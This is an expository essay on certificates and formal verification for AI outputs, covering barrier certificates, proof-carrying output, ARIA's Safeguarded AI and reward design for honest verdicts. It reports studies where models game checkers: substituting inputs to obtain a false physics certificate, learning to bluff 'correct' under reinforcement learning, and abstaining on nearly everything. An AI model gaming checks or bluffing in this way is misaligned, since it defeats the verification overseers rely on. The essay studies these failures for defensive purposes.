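On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square is larger than 1. The first term is at least x₁² and the second is at least x₂², so their sum is at least 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½, so the third term is at least −0.7. The fourth is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. B therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the motion always points inward.

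SMT solvers quickly confirmed the easier conditions, including that the controller's commands stay within their permitted range. The last condition involves a cosine and unbounded variables, so only one of the four solvers could handle it, and that solver ran out of time after 30 seconds. The model then proved the condition in Lean on its third attempt.

Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 systems this way. Solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions, and Lean proofs covered the other 43. Solvers took an average of 1.65 seconds per system when the formulas were polynomials. Using Lean for every condition took 8 to 11 minutes per system, but that includes searching for a proof, so checking an existing proof would probably be much faster.

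The exact conditions matter because earlier tools often check slightly easier ones. Some leave out a small region around the resting point or replace a cosine with an approximation. Of 51 systems that at least one of five earlier tools could handle, the tools verified 19 by their own standards. Under the exact conditions, only 11 of those 19 certificates passed, four failed, and the solver's result was inconclusive for the other four.

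### Why a learned certificate can be costly to check

For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function or barrier certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop. Training penalizes the network at any sampled state where it breaks the certificate's conditions. A verifier then searches all states for a counterexample, and any it finds goes into the next round of training.

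*Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) bases its approach on the observation that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. That holds for the divisor example. A barrier certificate is different because its conditions must hold in every state. Saying that no state breaks them is a "no" claim, so a neural network needs its own proof before it can serve as the certificate.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate how much computation is needed with a simple method that checks a grid of points and relies on a limit to how fast the function can change between them. If each variable needs 100 points, a system with two variables needs 10,000, and one with six needs a trillion. Better methods exist, but the researchers expect the computation needed to find and validate certificates to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

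Most of that work is wasted, since a machine visits only a tiny part of its possible states. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate while the machine is running. A monitor computes which states the machine could reach in the next few moments and verifies the conditions only there. If the conditions fail, it raises a warning early enough to trigger a fail-safe. In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, the monitor added little overhead. The guarantee reaches only a short way ahead, though, and it is useful only if a safe fallback exists, such as a car braking to a halt, which an aircraft can't do in midair.

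### Certified design loops

In engineering design, an ordinary program can often calculate whether a proposal works. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) connects a language model to such programs in five fields, from drone rotors to drug particles. Suppose a user wants an electrical filter that cuts off at about 1,000 hertz. The model proposes a 1,590-ohm resistor and a 100-nanofarad capacitor. The program applies the formula 1/(2πRC), gets 1,001 hertz, and certifies the design. If a design fails, the program reports which law it violates and by how much, and the model tries again.

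On 50 feasible goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid design 26 times on its own and 44 times with the program's help. Of the six assisted runs that failed, two timed out, three stalled, and one ended with the system wrongly declaring the goal impossible, but none produced a false certificate.

That last error again reflects the difference between certifying a "yes" and certifying a "no". The system declares a goal impossible after several different designs have failed for the same physical reason. These failures are evidence, but they don't rule out a design the model never tried. A certificate of impossibility would need a proof that covers every design, as the multipliers do in the workshop example.

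Vyas and Stoev also found that a certificate can be worthless even when the physics behind it is correct. They gave the model two stars with fixed masses of 36 and 29 suns and asked it to verify that their chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that determines their gravitational-wave signal, is 50 suns. The correct value is 28.1. In an early version of the system, the model could choose which masses to send to the program. In 10 of 15 trials of such impossible requests, it substituted other masses that fit the target and received a certificate for the wrong pair of stars. The repaired version reads fixed quantities directly from the user's goal and calculates the result itself. It gave no false certificates in 80 trials, including some in which the researchers had deliberately put a bug in the surrounding software. The divisor checker likewise needs its own copy of the two numbers,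 so that the model can't substitute others.

Both authors work for the company that makes the system, and 50 goals is a small test. But the design principle doesn't depend on the test results, because a model can't forge a value it has no way to write.

### Proof-carrying output

Many everyday questions have answers that follow from written rules. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output* for these questions. An authority publishes its rules as a formal test that returns pass or fail for a given set of signed inputs and an AI system's output. The AI system supplies a proof that its output passes, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the output.

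For a tax return, the inputs could be signed wage statements and the output could be the amount due. The proof would show that the amount follows from those statements under the published rules. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, for a self-driving vehicle's compliance with rules, and for explaining recommendations.

Under this proposal, the user also commits the question, the rules, the output, the proof, the checker's version and the time to an unalterable ledger before acting. The proof stays hidden until an audit. If the tax office later disputes the return, neither side can change its account of what the system produced or which version of the rules applied. A formal proof alone doesn't provide this, because a dishonest user could create one after the fact.

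Avni and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal doesn't cover free prose and doesn't establish that the inputs are authentic or the rules are right. If a taxpayer leaves out a wage statement, the system can prove the wrong amount of tax from genuine documents.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) makes a related proposal for AI agents. Each action would come with a short cryptographic proof that it satisfies an agreed policy, and the proof could keep private data hidden.

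### Certificates for the steps around a model

Some of the processing around a model's answer may be provable even when the answer is not. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes *semantic* correctness, such as whether a diagnosis is right, from *computational* correctness, such as whether a program added up the evidence scores correctly. Its certificates cover only computational correctness.

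One type of certificate covers actions. Before a model can delete a file, for example, a small program must check a proof that the deletion meets stated conditions. In a test with injected unsafe actions, this method blocked 67% of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The remaining third got through because nobody had written conditions that excluded them, not because the proofs or the checker failed.

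Another type covers answers based on documents. In Koomullil's example, a medical tool recommends a drug and reports that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, but the drug label it retrieved contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence could still be 95%. Koomullil's system therefore splits an answer into separate claims, records evidence for and against each, and blocks the answer if too much of it is contradicted.

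Koomullil revised the test's hypotheses along the way. In the final version, the system caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% to catch as many. But a language model judges whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and Lean certifies only the arithmetic performed on those judgments, so the result is only as reliable as a learned checker.

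### What a verified quotation proves

A program can easily confirm a quotation. The model gives the words and their location, and the program compares them with the document. This reliably catches invented quotations, but it shows only that the document contains those words.

Wang's survey, for example, states that if P and NP are different, then "co-HAMPATH is not an NP problem", meaning that the absence of a Hamiltonian path has no short certificate in general. That doesn't follow, because such certificates are missing only if NP and coNP differ, and as far as anyone knows, NP and coNP could be the same even if P and NP are not. A model that quoted this claim would pass any quotation check but mislead the reader.

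A correct quotation can also mislead when the next sentence contains an exception, or when a later document replaces the first. Ruling this out requires showing that no other relevant passage exists. That is feasible for a single contract, which a person or program can search in full, but not for the whole medical literature. Koomullil acknowledges that the system can't detect an error if the model repeats it consistently and the stored documents contain it too.

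Quotations still make checking much faster. A lawyer who receives the exact clause with its page number can read it in context in a minute instead of searching the contract. The certificate establishes only the source of the words, so the lawyer still has to interpret them.

### Forecasts, diagnoses and moral advice

Forecasts have no certificate because the events they predict haven't happened yet. A checker can still reject forecasts that contradict each other. For example, a model that gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday can't consistently give a 70% chance that it rains on both Saturday and Sunday. But a model could pass every consistency test and still be badly wrong about the weather.

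People can score a forecaster's record once the outcomes are known, but the score is only an average across forecasts. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores are well calibrated without external labeled data.

A diagnosis is already true or false when it is made, but finding out which may be expensive or dangerous. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules about when to accept a quick check of a language model's answer and when to use a more reliable one. It distinguishes *weak verification*, which is fast but unreliable, such as asking the model several times and seeing whether its answers agree, from *strong verification*, which is reliable but takes more work, such as careful inspection by the user. In medicine, the strong check might be a biopsy, which is independent of the model but expensive, and may cost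 more than the original diagnosis.

Moral advice lacks a specification to check it against. If a hospital publishes rules for allocating kidneys, a program can prove that a decision follows them. That proof doesn't show that the rules are fair, and people who disagree about their fairness would not accept the same formal test of it.

### Building AI safety on certificates

Some researchers want to make certificates the basis for deploying powerful AI. This approach takes its name, *guaranteed safe AI*, from a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. It needs a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI affects, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a certificate that the AI's actions meet the specification in the model.

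Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to show that this works. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for numerical safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. For example, a guarantee might limit how much an AI controlling a power grid could raise the probability of a blackout, compared with leaving the grid alone.

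The case for this approach is that nobody has to understand or trust the AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's thesis as revised in May 2026, Ammann argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it, and that the same will soon be true in science and engineering. If agents also supply proofs, a small team can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann cites an earlier US defense program in which formally verified software, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real machines, including a helicopter that carries people.

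The main difficulty with proofs about the physical world is that they apply only to a model of it. Vyas and Stoev acknowledge this about their own certificates. A drug particle may satisfy the standard equations for stability and still clump in the laboratory, because those equations leave out forces that water molecules exert near a surface. Searching hard for designs that pass can make the problem worse, since the search may favor designs whose stability the equations overestimate.

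Supporters can answer that engineers have always relied on imperfect models and that a stated assumption is easier to challenge than a hidden one. They can also add safety margins and measure how far reality departs from the model. Ammann proposes monitors that detect when incoming observations stop matching the model, and systems that hand over to a simpler backup controller.

This answer is convincing for a grid or a satellite, where the equations are well tested and someone can define a safe fallback. It is much weaker for an AI that advises a government or chats with millions of people. The AI's effects depend on what people decide to do, which nobody can reliably predict with equations, and "no serious harm" has no agreed formal definition. Researchers also can't test a society until it fails, as bridge designers can with steel.

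Safeguarded AI has since narrowed its plans, mainly for other reasons. According to Ammann, general AI models improved faster than the program had expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialized models to building open-source tools for modeling and verification. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

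ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, but existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. One of them models the supply chains that deliver medicines, based on interviews with more than 80 people who work in them. The original plan assumed that developers might not openly release the most dangerous general-purpose models, an assumption ARIA considers disproved. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role and Ammann became director. The program runs until the end of 2027.

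The program's turn to cybersecurity also moves it up the table to computer programs, where what people prove things about is much closer to what they run. Physical systems remain a later goal. For scientific models of climate, epidemics and other matters where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that the goal of verification may have to be consistency instead of correctness.

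## What does training teach when only some answers can be certified?

Most programs have no formal specification, so a model that judges them can give a certificate for the verdict "incorrect" but not for "correct". An input on which a program fails proves that it has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none. A developer who trains such a model therefore has to decide how to reward the verdict "correct".

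*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what models learn from such rewards. In one example, a function should return the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and goes up by d each time, which is a + (n − 1)d. A buggy version computes a + (n − 2)d. A model can answer "buggy" and give the input a = 1, n = 5, d = 2. The checker runs both versions on this input, gets 9 and 7, and accepts the input as a certificate. The model can also answer "correct" and be rewarded without any check.

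When a model is given a buggy program and answers "correct", Bottman and Oblomkov call the answer a *bluff*. If it answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample, they call the answer an *attempt*. "Bluff" describes the output and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

### When bluffing pays

Suppose the reward is b for the answer "correct" on any program, r for a counterexample that the checker accepts, and 0 for one that it rejects. Let p be the share of the model's attempts on buggy programs that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b every time and an attempt earns pr on average. Training should therefore favor attempts when

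pr > b.

A coding model with three billion parameters had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If b and r are both 1, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.735, which is less than the 1 earned by bluffing. If r is raised to 1.5, an attempt earns about 1.10, which is more than bluffing. With b still at 1, the two are equal when r = 1/0.735, or about 1.36. The experiments on code used b = 0.3 instead of 1, but only the ratio of r to b affects which choice is better.

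The same comparison appears within each group of answers during training. Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a group has eight answers to one buggy program, four bluffs and four attempts, and the checker accepts three of the attempts. With b = r = 1, the average reward is 0.875, so each bluff has an advantage of 0.125 and the attempts average −0.125. With r = 1.5, the average reward rises to 1.0625, so each bluff has an advantage of −0.0625 and the attempts average 0.0625.

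### Three tasks

The main experiments used Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. Suppose A and B are facts, C follows from A and B, and D follows from C. The model has to determine whether D is derivable. Here it is, and the certificate is the chain of steps from the facts to D. If the last rule instead derives D from F, then D is not derivable. The certificate is then the list of all derivable facts (A, B and C), and the checker confirms that no rule adds anything to the list and that D is not on it.

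Both verdicts can therefore have certificates here, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of b for "derivable" even without a valid proof. This made "derivable" the counterpart of "correct" in the code task, while they still had an exact checker and could generate as many problems as they needed.

The third task was grade-school mathematics. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, because the group's average rises by the same amount. "I don't know" then always earns b = λ, a right answer earns r = 1 + λ, and a wrong one earns nothing. Answering has the higher expected reward when p(1 + λ) > λ, where p is the model's accuracy when it answers. For p = 0.701, this holds when λ is below 2.34.

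### Where honesty collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, the share of underivable statements that it called underivable, or the share of mathematics problems that it answered. They counted a run as surviving if it ended with at least 60% honesty and as collapsed if it ended with 20% or less. The table gives the nearest values of pr/b on each side of the threshold at which all runs had the same outcome:

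| Task | p before training | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. That is a good result for a rule that has no fitted constants and needs only one measurement before training. But some runs with ratios below 1 didn't collapse either, and at ratios just above 1 the code models took much longer to recover than the rule implies.

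### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The simple rule considers only buggy programs. Half of the programs in the training set were correct, and for these "correct" is the right answer. At first the model calls some of them buggy, and training makes "correct" more likely. The same network judges both kinds of program, so this change carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty:

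p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. If all eight answers in a group have the same verdict, the group can't teach the model to prefer one verdict over the other. The extra term κ is the pull from the correct programs:

κ = s × (Wₒ × c) / (Wₜ × b).

Wₒ and Wₜ measure how uncertain the model's verdicts are on correct and buggy programs, respectively. A program that the model labels "buggy" with probability h adds h(1 − h) to the total for its group. This term is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and 0 when the verdict is certain. On a correct program, c is the reward for the right verdict minus the reward for the wrong one, which equals b in the code task. The factor s is how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program.

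For the coding model, s was 0.89 and Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Since p̃ was also a little lower than p, honesty should rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1. With r = 1.5 and b = 1, pr/b is only 1.10, so under the fuller condition honesty should fall at first, even though attempts earn more reward on average.

During training, κ then shrinks as the model settles its verdicts on correct programs, and p rises because the checker rewards only counterexamples that work. Honesty can recover if the model is still making attempts by then. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coding model caught fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then climbed to 39% by step 100.

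To test this explanation, the researchers removed the correct programs from training, which makes κ zero. At the same ratio, the model caught every buggy program by step 20, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

### Paying at random

Below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether attempts improve before they disappear, which is the race in the paper's title. To isolate the effect of improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a *lottery*, which ignored the certificate and gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with probability p, as measured before training. Both had the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average reward rose as the certificates got better.

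On the easier Datalog task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four runs with the checker fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The acceptance rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

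A rising acceptance rate could just mean that the model has stopped attempting hard problems. In a comparison of attempts late in training with the starting model's success on the same problems, about 11 points of a 12-point gain came from better certificates and only one from easier problems.

Above the threshold, lottery runs stayed honest too, but their certificates did not improve. A large enough reward therefore keeps the model giving the honest verdict, but the model needs a checker to get better at proving it.

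Before running the harder Datalog task at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov also predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker survived, but they ended 20% to 47% honest. All three lottery runs ended near 0%.

### Paying too much for certificates

According to the simple rule, a higher r can only help. But the push toward "buggy" also carries over to correct programs, where that verdict is wrong. The table shows the coding model after 100 steps at different ratios, with r given as if b were 1:

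| pr/b | r | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 1.29 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 2.72 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 4.08 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 3, the model called more than half of correct programs buggy, and Phi-3.5-mini did so for 48% of them. The researchers had predicted from measurements made before training that this damage would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 for both models.

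The test set had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so the coding model's overall accuracy was 73% before training. Only the run at a ratio of 2 improved on that, and only to about 77%. Higher ratios did less harm in Datalog because a valid proof of "derivable" earned a reward of 1, well above the 0.6 for an unproved claim. Even at a ratio of 3, the model answered "derivable" on 98% of the derivable cases.

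### Generous pay, then a cut

If a model's certificates improve during training, it can later stay honest at a lower reward that would have made it collapse at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a high reward r, then lowering it once the current acceptance rate p is high enough to keep pr > b at the new value.

On the easier Datalog task, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to the level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. On the harder task, the first phase rewarded only valid certificates and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then changed the ratio to 0.92, as measured for the original model. Three runs ended 78% to 82% honest and never fell below 67%, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

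The checker mattered in the generous phase too. After a generous phase with the lottery, p was still 0.76, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut, then recovered to 83%. The researchers tested the schedule only on Datalog, where too large a reward did little harm, so it is not yet known whether the schedule would preserve the correct programs in the code task.

### What a collapsed model still represents

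A collapsed model might have lost the ability to distinguish derivable statements from underivable ones, or its answers might only have stopped showing the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, and did not refit it afterwards. In ten collapsed models on the easier Datalog task, the probe still scored a random derivable statement above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

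The distinction was therefore still present inside models that answered "derivable" to almost everything. But the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it misclassified between 55% and 98% of underivable statements as derivable, the same error the models made. Anyone using such a probe to catch bluffs would need labeled examples to set a new cutoff. The result also comes from one synthetic task, and a probe can't show why a model gives a particular answer.

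These experiments all used small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and at most 200 training steps. The theory is a first-order approximation that uses average effects to predict the direction of one small step, not where a long run will end. Each code setting had only one run. The code task is artificial because the researchers had hidden tests that would have exposed every bluff and chose not to run them. A developer who ran such tests would reward bluffs only on bugs the tests miss. The comparison of pr with b should carry over to larger models because it follows from how the training works, but the exact thresholds may not.

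### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training that rewards abstention also usually does so without a check, since nothing certifies that a model doesn't know the answer. If training rewards only right answers, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) found that such a reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it.

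*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) lets the developer choose the penalty λ for wrong answers. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, which suits homework help, and 99% for a penalty of 100, which suits medical diagnosis.

A perfectly rational agent would do that, but a model in training may abstain too often. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics task, a penalty four times the break-even value made the model abstain on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering under that penalty was worthwhile only with at least 90% accuracy, and the model's accuracy on the problems it answered had reached only about 80% when it almost stopped answering. At 1.25 times the break-even value, accuracy rose fast enough that the model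 still answered 94% of problems.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why such a collapse is hard to reverse. Developers usually add a penalty to pull the model back when it moves too far from the starting model, but as answers become rare, this pull fades at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values toward zero, so training appears to be making progress. *KARL* (2026) finds a similar trap early in training, when most of the groups that teach abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

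The usual form of GRPO creates a further problem because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses are "I don't know" and the other is a wrong answer. The wrong answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Che and colleagues show that once the model rarely answers, it behaves as if every penalty were 1, so it answers when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

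*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the division and trained one model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. It also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, so that the largest penalties would not dominate. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the higher target.

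Another remedy changes what training maximizes. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that paying 0.4 for a safe fallback in a maze task made the model take the fallback every time. They replaced the average reward with

(1 − f) log P(success) + f log P(no error),

where f, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. Because of the logarithm, the first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. On competition mathematics, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success. The model must have abstained on more than 70% of the problems, which is reasonable given how few it could solve.

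Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. Their model always answers and reports a confidence score, and training rewards both accurate scores and correct answers. Once the model is in use, a program withholds answers with low scores. The reward for correctness matters because a model can earn the full reward for accurate scores by giving a useless answer with 0% confidence. This may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where two standard scoring rules led a small model to abstain about 99% of the time, while a third kept abstention below 1%.

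Some developers vary the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (2026) gives 1 for abstaining if all the model's sampled attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. For questions that lack necessary information, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model also explains what is missing. The explanation is something like a certificate for the abstention, although a learned checker judges it.

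### Training on counterexamples

Counterexamples are useful certificates in mathematics too, but few collections of them exist. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated about 575,000 candidate problems by removing assumptions from theorems in Lean. For example, every even number greater than 2 is composite. Without "greater than 2", the claim is false, and 2 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the removed assumption, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for proving that violation and the rest for proving the whole counterexample. Their model's first-try success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest existing model's.

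A model trained only on false claims may stop recognizing true ones. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate counterexamples. The share of true theorems it recognized as true then fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete counterexamples raised this share to 66%, although all the training claims were still false. A version that gave partial credit reached only 33%, even though it was about as good at finding counterexamples.

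The difference comes from how the two rewards treated giving up. With partial credit, an invalid counterexample could earn up to 0.35, while answering "none" was penalized 0.2, so the model learned to always offer a counterexample. Without partial credit, both earned zero. Partial credit worked well for the Dafny models, but their problems nearly always had a solution, so they had little need to learn when to give up.

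Training on faulty code has a similar side effect. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair buggy programs and rewarded them only for passing tests. Given correct programs to fix, the smallest model left 30.6% of them alone before training but only 19.3% afterwards. An additional reward for changing only the lines that needed it raised this to 48%, though training still included no correct programs. Verdict training can also overcorrect. *Euston* (2026) trained a model to label theorems true or false, and it became better at telling them apart, but as Bottman and Oblomkov point out, the share of true statements that it called false also rose, from 38.5% to 51.5%.

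In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge programs from coding contests as "accepted" or "not accepted". In an early run, they rewarded only the correct verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could score well by guessing "not accepted", and its use of testing tools fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one. They then reduced the reward for a correct "not accepted" without evidence to 0.05 and added 0.75 if the model gave an input that broke the program. A correct "accepted", as determined by the official tests, still received the full reward of 1. The share of faulty programs that the model could break rose from 41% to 63%, and the accuracy of its verdicts on a new test set rose from 71% to 87%.

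They also tried a 0.5 penalty for accepting a faulty program. On hard problems, this raised the share of "accepted" verdicts that were right from 78% to 81%, but lowered the share of acceptable programs the model recognized from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

### Setting the payments

The simplest way to avoid bluffing is to reward only valid certificates, which is possible when both verdicts can have them. In Datalog runs that gave a reward of 1 for a valid certificate on either verdict and 0 otherwise, models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. Bottman and Oblomkov also prove that if the reward depends only on the checker's result, at most one verdict can be a safe choice, the one with the higher reward when its certificate fails. Giving the same reward for a failed certificate on either verdict removes that advantage.

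For programs, the missing certificate would be a formal proof of correctness. Without one, a developer can't solve the problem by giving no reward for "correct", because the model would gain nothing by recognizing a correct program, and the reward for finding bugs would push it toward calling everything buggy. The reward for "correct" has to be high enough to prevent this and low enough that honest attempts still earn more. The right reward depends on the particular model's acceptance rate, so the developer has to measure that rate before training and again as the model improves.

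The same applies to abstention. A hospital may want 99% accuracy, but a penalty of 100 for wrong answers from the first step of training could make a model that is right 70% of the time stop answering. Starting with a lower penalty gives the model time to become more accurate. A developer can track the share of questions the model answers and the share of those answers that are right.

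## Can a false or empty claim still pass the checker?

A false or worthless claim can get past a checker in three ways. The formal statement may not mean what people think it means. The checker, or the software around it, may have a bug. Or the checker may test only part of what matters, so an output can pass without doing the task.

### Statements that are false, weak or empty

Developers test theorem-proving models on collections of Lean problems. Language models translated most of these problems from textbooks and competitions. Lean's kernel checks proofs of the translated statement but never compares that statement with the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 published versions of five widely used collections, totaling 10,318 problems. The audit programs raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they also produced proof of a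 fault, such as numbers that make the supposed theorem false.

| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Proved faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These counts are not error rates. Half of the proved faults come from the 199 axioms in ProverBench's files, which a model can cite instead of proving what they state. The totals also count a problem again for every version that contains it. Many warnings are harmless, and a language model that read the code around the ProverBench warnings dismissed about a third of them.

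Some of the faults come from Lean's arithmetic. Its natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 = 0. One FormalMath problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains all of M. But in Lean, b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. M still contains 2, so the formal statement is false and no model can prove it.

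Other statements are empty because nothing satisfies their assumptions. Another FormalMath problem describes a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies this, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. A model can therefore prove the theorem without any number theory, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof.

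A third group of statements is weaker than the original problems. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determine when equality holds. A common Lean version omits the equality condition.

Even auditors can misjudge a translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise as faulty because the Lean version doesn't require the space to be finite-dimensional, and they write that the result may fail without that requirement. But the result also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the Lean version is stronger than the exercise.

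Such faults can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers picked 20 problems with proved faults and gave them to two provers, which solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weak statements raise scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet. In training, an impossible statement only wastes attempts, as a question that is too hard would. An empty statement is worse, because a model earns reward for finding the contradiction.

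A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. An AI system called Aristotle solved the Lean version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Language models can also compare formal statements with the originals, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 labeled problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

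### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is almost a century old, is that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof was of the right statement, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. That kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of the independent kernel nanoda. Kumar had found the bug, and he used the proof in the launch of a company built on Candle, a different checker that he helped to write and prove correct. Claude and the people who reviewed the proof could see that it was not genuine.

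De Moura describes what happened next in an account that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False", the proposition that should never have a proof, and reported it. The Lean team posted a repair an hour later.

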